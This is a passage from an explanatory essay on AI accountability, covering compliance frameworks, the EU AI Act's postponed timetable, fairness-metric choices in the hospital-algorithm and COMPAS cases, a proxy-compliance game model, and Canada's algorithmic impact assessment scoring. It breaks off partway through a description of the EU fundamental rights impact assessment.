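# Accountability mechanisms for responsible AI: why compliance with a framework does not guarantee outcomes for the people affected

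## What accountability requires, and how it differs from compliance

Accountability mechanisms for responsible AI are procedures that make organisations answer for how the AI they build or use affects people. They range from impact assessments and audits to appeals and lawsuits. Suppose a woman applies for a job, and software that ranks CVs puts her below the cut-off, so no recruiter opens her application. The employer has published AI principles that include fairness. It has also published a bias audit, which New York City requires for some hiring tools, showing that the software selected men and women at similar rates. Her two-line rejection does not mention software, and nobody at the company is responsible for checking whether the ranking was right.

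Everything the employer published may be true. Its principles are part of a responsible-AI framework, a published set of principles, processes or controls that an organisation commits to following when it builds or uses AI. Compliance means doing what a framework, standard or law requires, and organisations usually prove it with a record, a test or a certificate. An outcome is what happens to a person because an organisation used a system. In this case, the system's output was a low score, and the outcome was a lost chance of a job. The audit compared groups, so its figures could be correct even if the software had misread this applicant's employment history.

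She is an affected person, someone a system helps make decisions about and who usually did not buy or choose it. The company that made the software is the provider, and the employer is the deployer. Often only the provider knows how the ranking works and only the deployer can reverse it, so she has no single party who can both explain the ranking and change it.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

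"Accountability" has more positive connotations than "compliance", and people use it loosely. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines it, for the study of European government, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

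Bovens argued that the definition of accountability should include possible consequences, although some scholars thought reporting and debate were enough. The possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever imposes one, distinguishes an account that someone can demand from information that an organisation volunteers. Bovens preferred the milder word "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still win redress for complainants. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister. An AI auditor is usually in the same position and can report a fault without having the power to order a repair.

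Publishing information helps a forum do its work, but it does not meet this definition because the information is not addressed to anyone in particular. Consulting people before a decision does not meet it either, because nobody has to justify the result afterwards. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which somebody can call it to account. A company that lists accountability among its values is using the word in the first sense, and may have no such arrangement in place.

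By this test, the employer in the example is transparent and perhaps compliant, but not accountable to the woman it rejected, because she cannot question it and it faces no consequences if the ranking was wrong. Conversely, an employer with no AI principles is still accountable to the court that hears a discrimination claim against it.

Bovens was writing about public authorities, which already answered to parliaments and courts. For AI, someone often has to create the forum. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, suggests several candidates, including voters, regulators, managers who review developers, and outside groups that start audits and publicise the results. Kun also describes the process as a series of states, from the delegation of a task to an AI system, through a request for explanation, a response, discussion, a judgement and a sanction, to an update of the system. Kun observes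 that writers on accountability usually leave out the update, although the purpose of the other steps is to improve future behaviour.

### From a principle to a changed outcome

When the starting point is a published principle, the chain grows longer. In the hiring example it has eight links:

1. **Principle.** The employer declares that its hiring will be fair.
2. **Measurable requirement.** Someone turns "fair" into a condition that the software could fail, such as a minimum ratio between the rates at which it selects women and men.
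3. **Assessment.** Before using the software, the employer works out whom it could harm, and how.
4. **Audit.** An examiner compares the software, or the employer's conduct, with the requirement.
5. **Publication.** The findings reach people outside the project.
6. **Decision.** Someone with power to act, perhaps a manager, a regulator or a judge, reads the findings and orders something.
7. **Change in the system.** Engineers alter the software, recruiters alter how they use it, or the employer drops it.
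8. **Change in outcomes.** Applicants whom the old system would have wrongly turned away now get interviews.

Most proof of compliance comes from the first five links, because those produce documents. A break at any later point can still leave applicants no better off. If each of the seven steps from one link to the next worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, a principle would reach applicants only about 48% of the time (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). These figures are only illustrative, and real failures probably cluster, but a series of fairly reliable steps can still be unreliable overall.

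In Kun's diagram, a system can change straight after a request for information, without any judgement or sanction. Bovens noted that officials who expect a bad verdict often adjust their policies in advance. An employer might quietly repair its software the month before an audit, and the clean report would not show that repair, which was the audit's main benefit. This makes it hard to judge an audit by its findings alone.

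The affected person needs a separate route to accountability, made up of notice, explanation, appeal and remedy. An applicant ranked by software first has to learn that it ranked her. She then needs a reason specific enough to dispute, which some laws now entitle people to demand. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* points out that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a result, which makes it hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly in hiring or in a claim for benefits. After that she needs a person with authority to overturn the ranking, and finally a remedy, meaning correction, reversal or compensation.

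Either route can work while the other fails. An audit may lead the employer to fix the software for next year's applicants but do nothing for her. Or she may win her appeal and get the interview, but the software then makes the same mistake about somebody else. The employer can avoid the second failure by having someone count successful appeals and treating them as evidence about the system.

### The guidelines of 2019 and their critics

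Organisations mostly began with the first link. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

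Authors agreed on these words but disagreed about what they meant and how to put them into practice. Those who called for transparency variously wanted organisations to disclose source code, data use, a system's limitations or even investments in AI. Calls for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while the private sector mostly proposed technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues filed remedy and redress, which matter a great deal to someone wrongly rejected, under justice and fairness rather than counting them as a separate principle.

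Many of these documents had settled on principles much like the classic four of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance was misleading because medical principles depend on supports that AI development lacked. Doctors share the aim of promoting patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to act in patients' interests, while a developer's company owes such duties chiefly to its shareholders. Doctors also inherit detailed standards of good conduct from their profession's long history. Medicine has tested methods for turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and licensing boards. Malpractice law and professional sanctions can end a doctor's career, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional body can generally keep working.

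The research on codes of conduct that Mittelstadt cites supports the same conclusion. One study found that the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations had built them into their culture and actively enforced them. None of this research tested AI principles directly, and Mittelstadt concedes that principles have not fully succeeded in medicine either. The case therefore rests on an analogy, though a fairly close one, since a company's AI principles are effectively a code of conduct.

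Since 2019 the gaps in method and in legal accountability have narrowed. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed that internal auditors check a system against the company's declared principles before deployment. Standards bodies have written procedures that organisations can adopt, and legislators have begun to introduce penalties. But the gap in loyalties has hardly narrowed. Neither the leading standards nor the European Union's AI Act obliges an employer or a software company to put the affected person's interests first.

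### Voluntary, certified and binding instruments

The best-known voluntary instrument is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policy and assign responsibility), map (establish the context and what could go wrong), measure (test) and manage (decide which risks to treat, and treat them). The framework lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, reliability and fairness, but each organisation decides how much of each quality is enough, and no inspector checks the result.

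NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is also open to political revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above the framework's online text. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for super intelligence, so companies that claim to follow NIST will soon have to specify which version they mean.

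ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, is a standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, risk reviews and internal checks through which an organisation runs its AI work. Adoption is voluntary unless a customer or contract requires it. An outside certifier can examine those arrangements and issue a certificate, which is why the unsigned online guide *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* lists the standard as the certifiable complement to NIST's. Because the certificate covers the process, an employer could legitimately hold it while its software ranked applicants badly, provided it had working procedures for noticing and dealing with such faults.

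The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law enforced by fines. It bans some practices, including social scoring, and places heavier duties on high-risk uses such as CV-sorting software and credit scoring. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, meet accuracy requirements and make human oversight possible. Many of these duties are still procedural, and providers do much of the checking themselves. Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, only biometric systems can require an outside assessment body, so the maker of a CV-sorting tool assesses its own conformity.

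Most of those high-risk duties do not yet apply. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to apply to uses such as hiring. The new timetable is as follows.

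| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules outside the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and public benefits |
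| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products (Annex I) |

Legislators attributed the delay mainly to technical standards and national supervisory authorities not being ready on time. The standards matter because the Act presumes that a system which meets a published harmonised standard also meets the corresponding legal duty. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. Without the others, the chain has a principle but no measurable requirement. A provider knows that its system must be accurate and free of harmful bias but has no agreed test of either.

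Critics of the postponement want different things. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that legislators postponed them without fixing them. A rejected applicant has nearly the opposite complaint. Discrimination and data protection law still apply to her case, but she goes without the new protections for sixteen more months. The amendments also loosened a duty already in force. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, and the new article expressly frees them from guaranteeing any particular level of it.

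The later dates also widen an exemption for older systems. A system already on the market when the high-risk duties start to apply has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If one unit is sold before the duties start, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

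## Turning a principle into a requirement inside an organisation

Until the missing European standards appear, a company that has promised fairness has to decide for itself what that requires. An employee, often a data scientist with a launch date to meet, has to turn fairness into a numerical test that the software can pass or fail. That means choosing what the software predicts, which groups to compare, which statistic to compare them on, and where to set the cut-off for selection. Each of these technical choices can change who gets the job, the benefit or the treatment.

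### Choosing what to predict

Software of this kind learns from past records to predict some quantity in them, which developers call the label. The label often stands in for something nobody recorded. For example, an employer wants to predict who will do a job well but may have only supervisors' ratings, which reflect whatever prejudices the supervisors had.

The best-documented case of a badly chosen label comes from American health care. High-risk care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software is applied to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one widely used product's scores for 6,079 Black and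 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They also had the product's inputs, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records. Outsiders rarely get all of this for a commercial system.

At that hospital, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them. The scores understated Black patients' need relative to White patients'. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same scores.

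The software underestimated Black patients' needs because it was trained to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. On average they do, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which makes care harder to reach even for insured people, and to mistrust and discrimination within the health system. Race was not among the software's inputs, but an accurate forecast of spending still reproduced this gap.

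The product was fair as a forecast of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. An analyst who compared predicted with actual costs for each group would have passed it, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional checks of a measure's validity would have passed it too. The developers' mistake was to treat cost as a measure of need, which they did before there was anything to test.

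To estimate how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically marked for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A better label would not achieve that much by itself, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which no software could know in advance. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three versions of the software on the same records, changing only the quantity predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring 3% when the software predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions version was worse at forecasting spending. The patients it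 ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the version trained on total cost.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients in its own national data and found the same bias. Together they tested a label that combined health with cost. This reduced Black patients' excess of chronic conditions over White patients with the same scores by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. They hoped to build the change into a later version of the product, but the study gives no evidence that any patient had yet received different care.

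A bad label can be detected without millions of records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that picked out the least biased of the same three labels using a sample of 1,024 patients. But somebody first has to suspect the label and then find another measure of need to compare it with.

### Choosing the groups

The hospital software was biased without ever using race, yet leaving out the sensitive attribute is still a common first idea for removing bias. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people who build AI in companies, describes practitioners who tried this by deleting sex from the data. Deletion also makes bias harder to find, since nobody can compare groups that the data do not record. Some companies, such as lenders, have little choice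 because the law limits their collection and use of demographic data.

Where demographic data exist, someone has to decide how to group people. Obermeyer and colleagues put all patients who identified as Black in one group, whatever other identities they reported, and compared them with patients who identified only as White. They acknowledge that this prevented them from studying overlapping racial and ethnic identities.

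An audit can miss a disparity if it compares the wrong groups. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications each from Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and its software selects 10 Black women, 30 Black men, 30 White women and 10 White men. The selection rate is 20% for women, for men, for Black applicants and for White applicants. An auditor who checked sex and race separately would find no disparity, even though Black women were selected at a third of the rate of Black men.

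### Choosing the metric

Even after the label and the groups are settled, "fair" can mean several things. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, reprints a 2020 *Nature* article in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus set out some popular definitions. Demographic parity requires the software to select the same proportion of every group, and the four-fifths rule in American hiring is a relaxed form of it. Equality of opportunity requires the same selection rate in every group among people who merit the benefit, such as borrowers who repay their loans. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar results, so someone has to decide who counts as similar.

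Definitions of fairness can conflict, as they did in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of Black and White defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that both findings were correct and that the equal reliability made the unequal error rates unavoidable.

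The proof relates four quantities:

- the **base rate** (p), the share of a group who really are what the tool is looking for;
- the **positive predictive value** (PPV), the share of the tool's flags that are correct;
- the **false-negative rate** (FNR), the share of real cases that the tool misses;
- the **false-positive rate** (FPR), the share of everyone else whom the tool flags wrongly.

The real cases that the tool catches make up a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged people as a fraction of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p turns this into a fraction of the people who should not have been flagged at all:

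FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false-negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false-positive rates have to differ. Suppose a benefits agency uses software to flag possibly overpaid claims. In both groups below, 80% of the flags are correct and the software misses 20% of the overpaid claims.

| | Group A | Group B |
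|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overpaid (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Overpaid and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Correctly paid but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Correct flags (PPV) | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| Missed overpayments (FNR) | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| Wrongly flagged (FPR) | 100 of 500 = **20%** | 40 of 800 = **5%** |

The agency can truthfully report that its flags are equally reliable for both groups, even though a correctly paid claimant in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. If the agency requires a false-positive rate of 5% for both groups and keeps its flags 80% reliable, the formula shows that the software must miss 80% of the overpayments in group A. This conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the flags are never wrong.

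In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. If the ratings were equally reliable for both groups and missed the same share of reoffenders in each, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders.

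Base rates are measurements and can be biased in the same way as labels. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that recorded crime partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups, so part of the difference between 51% and 39% may come from policing. Chouldechova's formula holds whether or not the gap is real.

An organisation that is free to choose its fairness metric can often find one that it passes. One study in the review by Deng and colleagues found that many practitioners ran every metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

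### Choosing the threshold

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated anything above 4 as high-risk, but some critics argued for a cut-off of 7. Chouldechova found a large imbalance in errors at both cut-offs. Raising a cut-off reduces false alarms but makes the tool miss more real cases. Estimates that Chouldechova cites put the cost of missing a reoffender at between 2.6 and more than 15 times the cost of a false alarm. With a range that wide, someone has to judge how much each kind of mistake matters, because data alone cannot settle the cut-off.

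The harm also depends on what happens after a flag. Chouldechova shows this with a simple sentencing rule in which a high-risk rating brings a longer penalty. The difference in average penalty between two groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in their flag rates. If the benefits agency suspends payments for eight weeks after every flag, correctly paid claimants in group A lose 1.6 weeks of income on average and those in group B lose 0.4. If the agency only telephones to check the details, they lose almost nothing. Every fairness metric computed from the software's output would be the same in both cases.

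### What a certificate covers

Different parts of one company may make these choices differently. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports on an assessment of a multinational with more than 50 business units, carried out by researchers at Stanford University and the luxury-goods group LVMH. The company's head office had issued a charter for every unit that listed fairness, explainability and privacy. Each unit had to find its own way of following the charter, and head office was still developing the means to check whether they did. Practice and accountability for overseeing risks both varied by region and function.

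A certifier who examines such a company against ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, can check who is responsible for each risk, whether staff followed the company's own review procedure and kept records, and whether managers acted on the problems they found. A company whose units all improvised would probably fail some of these tests. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues think the standard gives clearer lines of accountability than NIST's framework, although it assumes that companies can carry it out, and decentralised ones may not be able to.

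Under the standard, the company chooses the label, the groups, the metric and the threshold. If the standard had existed when the hospital software was in development, the manufacturer could have documented its decision to predict cost and shown that the forecasts were accurate for both races. It could also have pointed out that the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, used cost prediction to judge the ten most widely used products of this type. A certifier could reasonably have accepted this evidence. Somebody had to compare the scores with medical records to find the bias, and certifying a management system does not involve that comparison.

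### Why organisations comply symbolically

A company can also write good requirements and then carry on as before. In an influential 1977 paper, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures, such as policies, departments and evaluation procedures, partly because outsiders expect them. When those structures get in the way of daily work, the organisation keeps them on paper but lets the work continue without following them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, since the people who write the policy may have different jobs and deadlines from the people who build the product.

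Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), compares two surveys that suggest the gap between adopting principles and acting on them is persistent. In the 1990s, Weaver, Treviño and Cochran studied the ethics programmes of the thousand largest American companies. Most had adopted low-cost measures such as written codes, but they varied widely in how far they acted on them. Bughin's 2024 study of large firms found that "extensive operationalization remains rare" for responsible AI.

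Law can encourage the same behaviour. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law, which gave little detail about how to comply. Personnel professionals created written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Judges came to accept these structures as evidence that an employer had behaved properly, often without asking whether they worked. An ineffective policy can be worse for a rejected applicant than no policy, because the employer can cite it in its defence.

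Deng and colleagues call the result symbolic compliance and note that the legal scholar Ari Waldman later observed it in privacy law. They suspect it is already emerging in responsible AI, and some of the studies they review fit that suspicion. In finance, recruitment and health care, where anti-discrimination and privacy laws already applied, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave it systematic support or staff who knew how to do it.

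### A model of proxy compliance

Visible compliance with little behind it may also be a provider's most profitable option. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to work out when. The provider first chooses auditability, *t*, which is how much evidence its system yields to anyone who checks, and mitigation, *e*, which is how much the provider does to prevent harm. The deployer buys the system only if *t* reaches a floor set by a procurement rule or a certificate, and then chooses how much monitoring, *m*, to do.

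Harm occurs with probability θ − *e*, where θ is the risk if the provider does nothing. The regulator can punish the provider only with evidence, and the probability of finding some rises with both auditability and monitoring:

p(t, m) = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

(This p is unrelated to Chouldechova's base rate.) The constants α and β set how much each activity helps. The last two parts of the model describe the surroundings. The switching cost, *s*, is what the deployer would lose by changing provider. Independent audit capacity, Δ, is the provider's exposure to checks that neither it nor the deployer controls.

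The deployer monitors because evidence lets it recover part of its losses, but a deployer that cannot afford to leave has little bargaining power, so a higher *s* leads to less monitoring. The provider anticipates this. Once it has met the floor, further auditability costs money and raises the chance of a penalty, so it stops exactly there. It sets mitigation at

e* = (λF/k) × (H + Δ)

up to a maximum of θ, at which point no harm remains. Here λF is the scale of the penalty, k is the cost of mitigation, and H is the exposure created by the provider's own auditability and the deployer's monitoring. Burnat and Davidson define proxy compliance as an outcome in which auditability sits at the floor while mitigation falls short of the level that would be best for society.

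In the worked example, the risk without mitigation is 0.6, the floor is 0.2, and the best level of mitigation is 0.6, which would eliminate the harm.

| Setting | Switching cost (s) | Independent audit (Δ) | Monitoring | Mitigation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
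| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

All three providers satisfy the procurement rule equally well, so a buyer who looked only at their paperwork could not tell which one had left a 37% chance of harm. In the last row, monitoring falls to zero because no harm remains to detect.

Independent audit accounts for nearly all of the effect in that row. Burnat and Davidson's proof shows that, with these numbers, a Δ of about 0.42 eliminates the harm however much it costs to switch. Mandatory incident reporting and liability tied to the harm itself also move the model towards accountability. Reporting gives the regulator a source of evidence outside the provider's control, and liability gives the provider a reason to act even when evidence is scarce. An audit counts towards Δ only if the auditor is independent and has real access, so an audit by someone who depends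 on the provider's goodwill adds little.

Burnat and Davidson describe their numbers as illustrative and did not fit them to data. Their model has one provider, one deployer and a single moment of choice, and it assumes that everyone knows the size of the risk. That assumption does not fit the hospital software well, since its manufacturer seems not to have known about the bias and helped to correct it without any penalty. The model is better suited to companies that know about a harm and are weighing what it would cost to fix. Where a company has made an honest mistake about the label, somebody has to discover the mistake before any incentive can encourage the company to correct it.

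### What studies of industry practice have found

Research inside companies gives a mixed picture. Deng and colleagues collected 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, in which researchers gathered evidence from people working on AI in industry. They found clear growth in three areas:

- **Awareness.** Early studies often met developers who had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work. In one later study, a researcher returned in 2023 to 26 people first interviewed in 2020, and they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.
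- **Roles.** Companies now employ dedicated engineers, designers and policy analysts for work that once depended on individual enthusiasts.
- **Documentation.** Records of how teams built and tested their systems have become more standard, and some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

Organisations have not provided enough training and support for responsible AI work. More than 120 of the studies reported that even people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise for it, and more than 120 reported that companies gave it lower priority than other AI development. Staff described understaffed teams and deadlines that left time only for superficial checks. Some feared that the work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. More than 100 studies found the available tools and guidelines too general to apply to a particular product.

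The evidence comes mostly from what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, with 27 participants on average, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence that companies have more policies and specialists than they did in 2019, but weak evidence that these change the products. It offers very little evidence about applicants or patients, because the studies were about the people who build the systems. Most of the studies also predate the wide use of generative AI in companies or did not focus on it.

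Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, dispute the idea that there is a gap between principles and practice that the right toolkit can bridge. They did fieldwork in three startups that were revising both their principles and their ways of working, and found that the two developed together, changed with circumstances and followed no fixed order. If that is typical, a model that runs from a principle to a changed outcome is too simple, because a problem with a product may lead a team to rewrite the principle.

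Three startups already working on their principles are a narrow sample, though. In a small company, the person who drafts the values may also choose the label, which is hardly possible in a multinational with 50 business units. Deng and colleagues found that startups had more trouble than large technology companies finding time and support for responsible AI. Even where principles and practice are thoroughly entangled, the people a system affects can still be badly treated. The fieldwork examined how the startups worked, not what happened to those people.

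### Process as a first step

Process rules are still defensible because a company cannot find a biased label, let alone replace it, without an inventory of its systems, someone responsible for them and records. Rules can lead companies to put these in place even before anyone enforces them. Several studies in the review by Deng and colleagues found that companies wrote policies, created posts and set money aside because they expected regulation. Staff who had failed to win a budget on ethical grounds could get one by pointing to legal risk.

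Process requirements can also reduce harm in Burnat and Davidson's model. When their equations are solved with a floor of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the probability of harm falls from 0.37 to about 0.19, even with high lock-in and no independent audit. That is a bigger improvement than easier switching achieves in their example. But the floor is a level of real auditability, so the result holds only if the required documents let someone detect a harm. Adding more reassuring statements would not raise *t*.

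The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that AI risk management, on its current path, will multiply technical procedures that suit large technology companies and their experts but will not reduce harm enough. The 161 studies cannot confirm or refute this forecast because so few of them measured any effect.

An organisation may stop at the first step if the rule requires only that a process exist. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators focus less on exhaustive reports and more on requiring organisations to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they identified. Such a rule would have required the manufacturer of the hospital software to explain why cost was an acceptable substitute for need, and for which patients it might not be.

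## Impact assessments and public registers

Some governments already require an impact assessment, a structured examination of how a system is likely to affect people, before anyone uses the system. A public register is a list where outsiders can see which systems exist.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a federal department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it puts an automated decision system into production. The duty covers software that only advises an official as well as software that decides alone. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, coverage depends on whether the decision could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

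The department fills in an online questionnaire about its own system. In its May 2026 guide to the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the Secretariat recommends a team that knows the service, the data and the software. The department must consult its lawyers from the start, and should consult privacy officials and diversity specialists. It answers the questions at the beginning of the design phase and again before launch, in case engineers have built something different from the plan. It then publishes the later version.

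Sixty-five questions measure risk, and the answers can add up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, and questions about the effects on people, including how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it, are worth up to 52. The total, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four levels the system falls into.

| Level | Expected impact | Score | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
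|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | Software alone | Nobody in particular |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | Software alone | Nobody in particular |
| III | High | 51–75% | A person | The head of the department |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The last two columns list the duties in the directive as the government first issued it in 2019. From Level II upwards, that version also required some form of expert review, which another government employee could carry out. The government has amended the directive, but the requirements for expert review and human involvement still become stricter as the level rises. The directive does not ban any system outright because of its score, but at every level the department has to test the system, monitor its outcomes and give people a way to challenge decisions.

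Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as checking its data for bias or keeping an audit trail. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score.

Suppose a department wants to use software to decide applications for a disability benefit, and its answers about risk score 93 of 169 points, or 55%. That puts the system at Level III, where the 2019 rules require a person to make every final decision. The department also scores 62 points for mitigation, just above the 80% threshold for a 15% deduction from the risk score. The deduction leaves about 79 risk points, or 47%, which lowers the system to Level II, where software may decide alone. (Deducting 15 percentage points instead would leave 40%, which is also Level II.) With 61 mitigation points, the system would have stayed at Level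 III.

The deduction is reasonable if the mitigation works, because clean data and a good appeals process make a system less dangerous. But the points depend on the department's own account of its measures. If the department overstates them, applicants lose the human decision-maker and get safeguards that may not protect them. The department could score zero for consultation, which is worth only 10 points, and still qualify for the deduction, because the other mitigation questions are worth 67.

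The guidance also tells departments that do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. A department that bought its software and knows little about the data behind it could receive a lower risk score than one that investigated and found problems. Departments must be ready to produce evidence for their answers on request, and outsiders can dispute a published assessment, but both checks depend on someone choosing to question the answers.

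An assessment can have most of these weaknesses even when the people completing it are honest. The maker of the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have answered every question about accuracy in good faith, because it apparently did not know that predicting patients' costs put Black patients at a disadvantage.

A low score can also leave affected people unaware of a system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system used in processing benefit claims show 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, which put it at Level I. At that level, the directive required no peer review and no notice to claimants. The published assessment may be the only place where a claimant could learn that the system exists.

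### The European Union's version

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, which has no score or levels. The duty starts in December 2027 and applies to public bodies and private organisations that deliver public services (Gemeente.nu, *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan*, 2026). It also applies to some other organisations, mainly lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness and insurers that use it to assess risks or set prices for life and health cover. Ordinary private employers are exempt, even though the Act classes CV-sorting software as high-risk, so Article 27 does nothing for applicants whom an employer's software ranks below the cut-off.

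In the text that legislators adopted in 2024, the deployer has to describe six things before it first uses a high-risk system:

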